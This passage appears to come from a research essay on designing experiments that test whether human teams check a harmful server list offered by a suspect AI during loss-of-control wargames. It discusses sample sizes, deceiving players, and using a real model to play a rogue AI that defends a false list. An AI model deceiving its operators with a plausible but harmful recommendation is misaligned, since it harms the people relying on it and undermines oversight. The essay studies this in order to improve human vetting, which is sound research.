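| 70% to 60% | 356 | 712 | 2,136 | 8,544 |

For comparison, RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* draws on 26 games. Even if all 26 had used one scenario and half had faced a short deadline, researchers would have had about a one-in-six chance of detecting a fall in the rate of checking from 70% to 50%. They would have had an 80% chance of detecting a fall only if the rate had dropped to about 18%.

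The same 186 runs can also compare the two sources, because researchers would also assign the source at random. Other comparisons need more runs. Only about 93 of the 186 would involve a harmful list, which gives roughly an even chance of detecting a 20-point difference in how often teams use a harmful list under the two deadlines. Researchers might also ask whether a deadline reduces checking more when the help comes from the outside AI than when it comes from the suspect system. To detect a 20-point difference between those two reductions, they would need about four times as many runs, or around 744.

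### Why twelve players aren't twelve results

An exercise would need to count teams rather than players, because a dozen people in a room hear each other's opinions about the list. If one engineer says the logs look wrong, the other eleven may become suspicious, and if the most senior person says there's no time, the rest may drop the subject. In either case, the players' answers largely reflect one person's remark rather than twelve independent judgments.

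Statisticians allow for similar answers within groups by dividing the number of people by 1 + (k − 1) × r, where *k* is the size of each group and *r* measures how alike its members' answers are, from 0 (no more alike than chance) to 1 (identical). Shenk and colleagues had 119 participants in ten exercises, or about 12 in each. If researchers had asked every participant privately whether to trust an AI's list, and *r* had been 0.5, the 119 answers would have counted as about 18 independent ones. If everyone within each exercise had given the same answer, they would have counted as ten. A team that makes one joint decision supplies one result, regardless of its size.

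Even if each team received four offers, the study would still need about 90 teams, assuming a correlation of 0.3 between a team's decisions. A team whose first list turned out to be false would treat the second with more suspicion, so the response to the first offer should be the main measure. Giving the same team a short deadline and then a long one has a similar problem. In Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment, people kept working fast after the timers were removed.

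Using smaller teams is a better way to reduce the number of players needed. Testing analysts individually would give one result per person, but they would have no colleague to ask for a second opinion. Members of a three-person team could ask each other, and 186 such teams would need 558 players. This is feasible online, where Letchford and colleagues collected 447 usable three-player games of SIGNAL. Each game took about an hour, compared with four hours for the board version.

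Face-to-face exercises could also reach this number of runs. RAND has done far more than 186 runs, but it spreads them over many scenarios, and the scenarios that Girven counted averaged fewer than six runs each. Smith and colleagues say they will look for trends once they have enough runs of an individual scenario. To study vetting, an organisation like RAND would have to repeat one scenario, unchanged, far more often than it has so far.

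### Players who expect treachery

Players who are watching for betrayal will probably check more than they would at work, in every version of the study. The comparison between deadlines might still be valid, since both groups would be equally suspicious. But if nearly every team checks everything, any effect of the deadline would be hard to detect.

Small cues can change how people play. SIGNAL's testers behaved differently when a fictional country looked even slightly like a real one, so the designers redrew the map and avoided making any country red. An AI in a vetting study should therefore have a dull name and a routine job. It could also answer several minor questions correctly before it offers the list, as a tool in daily use would have done.

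Organisers could run a separate comparison in which every team gets its list from the company's usual assistant, but only half of the teams know beforehand that the exercise concerns rogue AI. The other half would be invited to an ordinary cyberattack exercise. The difference in checking between the two halves would estimate how much of the checking in other exercises came from the theme, which would help in interpreting past games. Organisers can't hide the theme from teams that receive help from the suspect system, because those teams have to know that there is one.

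Hiding the theme means deceiving the players, and this needs more justification than a false list does. People who join a wargame accept that its characters may lie, but they haven't agreed to be misled about what the researchers are studying. A reasonable compromise is to tell players at the start that the organisers will hold back some details, explain everything at the end, and then let anyone withdraw their data. The organisers should record results under team numbers so that employers can't trace a decision, such as cutting off the hospital, to a particular person.

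Deception also creates practical problems. Officials who feel tricked may not come back, and those who enjoyed the exercise may tell colleagues about the list before they take part. Organisers can limit leaks by running many teams on the same day. They should also tell teams that received a harmful list that others received sound ones, or those players may conclude that they should refuse help from every AI.

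### Who decides whether the help works?

SIGNAL uses fixed rules instead of referees, which keeps a referee's opinions out of the result and lets researchers repeat the game exactly. In a vetting study, the organisers would write down in advance which servers are infected, what each check reveals and how long it takes.

Fixed rules limit what players can do. SIGNAL's designers had to simplify players' options to keep the game short enough to learn. A menu of permitted checks would be worse, because it would remind players to check and would leave out any method the organisers hadn't thought of. The organisers could instead build a practice network with real logs and real (harmless) test code on the infected machines. Players could then examine the network however they liked and find the answer on the machines. For anything outside the network, such as a call to a contractor, a referee who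 doesn't know whether the list is harmful could read out a prepared reply.

### A person or a real model as the AI

For players to open and test the help they are offered, software has to supply at least part of it. Reddie (2024) lists play between humans and machines among the next steps for experimental wargaming.

In the five-turn NATO game that Wolfe describes, ChatGPT played Russia and the organisers recorded all its output. Its strategy stayed consistent, which suggests that a commercial model can sustain a role throughout an exercise. But specialists on Russia found it too logical and measured. The instructions penalised escalation and gave weights to Russian institutions, but didn't describe how Vladimir Putin takes risks. A model told only to act as a rogue AI might be just as logical and measured, and players could learn to recognise that pattern.

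Wolfe recommends giving the AI a clear objective that the organisers can see throughout, and having it record the alternatives it rejected. In a vetting study, that record might help show whether the AI left something off a list deliberately or by mistake, though a model's account of its reasons isn't always reliable. Answers as fast as those in the NATO game would act as a second deadline unless the organisers fixed the delay before each reply.

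The main drawback of using a real model is that no two teams would have the same conversation. The same question might expose the false list for one team and get a plausible answer for another. The organisers could reduce this variation by writing the list themselves and using the model only to answer questions about it, with the same version and instructions every time. They would need to test beforehand whether the model defends the list consistently, because a commercial model's safety training may lead it to refuse to defend a harmful list or to reveal, when asked, that the list is false. The model should also have no connection to outside systems, given what agents did during tests in 2026.

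Snow Globe can also write injects and judge outcomes, and In-Q-Tel had already used it for scenarios about responding to AI incidents. A vetting study should not use the same model as adviser and referee, because the referee might accept the adviser's errors as facts. The study would also have to assign the assistants' personalities. Players chose them in the April 2025 game, so any difference between the assistants could have come from the players.

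Some teams could have a person instead of an AI behind the same chat window, working from the same list and notes. If those teams checked about as often as the teams with an AI, researchers could rely more on earlier games in which a person spoke for the AI.

### Scarce officials and secret results

Running 186 exercises the size of Shamir and colleagues' European ones would take 2,790 to 3,720 senior officials, more than any organiser will get.

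The engineers and analysts who would handle the list suit most of the study better than officials do, and there are far more of them. Officials could play a shorter version that tests whether they ask where a recommendation in their briefing came from. Reddie treats the difference between elite and other players as a sampling question, and SIGNAL's researchers surveyed every player's national security expertise so they could examine that difference. Around 40 teams of engineers and 40 of officials would be enough to detect a 30-point difference between the two groups on the same task.

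Secrecy is harder to solve. A power company won't want to announce that half its staff accepted a false list, and a government may classify the result. Using a fictional company and an unclassified scenario would remove some objections. Several organisations could also run the same exercise and send only their counts to an independent body, which would publish the combined figures. They should commit to publishing the results and to the scoring rules before the first run, or the worst results may never appear.

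Letchford and colleagues published SIGNAL's rules and planned to release anonymised data so others could build on their work. A vetting study could do the same, but the list of infected servers would have to stay secret until the last team had played.

### What small discussions can find

A controlled study measures what its designers thought to look for. If they choose the wrong decision to study, 186 runs will measure it precisely but be of little use. Smith and colleagues argue for this reason that games suit problems in which nobody yet knows which factors matter or how they are related. RAND's exercises also require little of the players, so the researchers can hear from many kinds of people.

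A study that gave every team a working line to a contractor would not have revealed the compromised phone network that one Robot Insurgency group foresaw, and would have made second opinions look easier to get than they may be. A study that begins with a declared emergency would miss the kind of argument that delayed the European officials. A discussion among a real company's staff might reveal that the only offline machine is in another city, or that the lawyers would forbid anyone to open the AI's message.

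SIGNAL's designers regard experimental wargames as a complement to traditional ones, and admit that theirs lacks the conversation with professional policymakers that a seminar game provides. A study of vetting should probably start with discussions to find out who would receive an AI's offer and which checks they would think of. Its designers can then build those checks into the experiment, and take any surprising results back to the same kinds of people to ask why they occurred.

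Existing exercises could help measure vetting with almost no extra work. RAND used a standard note-taking template for its economic games. Such a template could include three extra lines to record where an important claim came from, whether anybody asked for evidence, and what the group did next. If the organisers also included one message from an AI offering help, their after-action report could at least record whether anyone questioned it.
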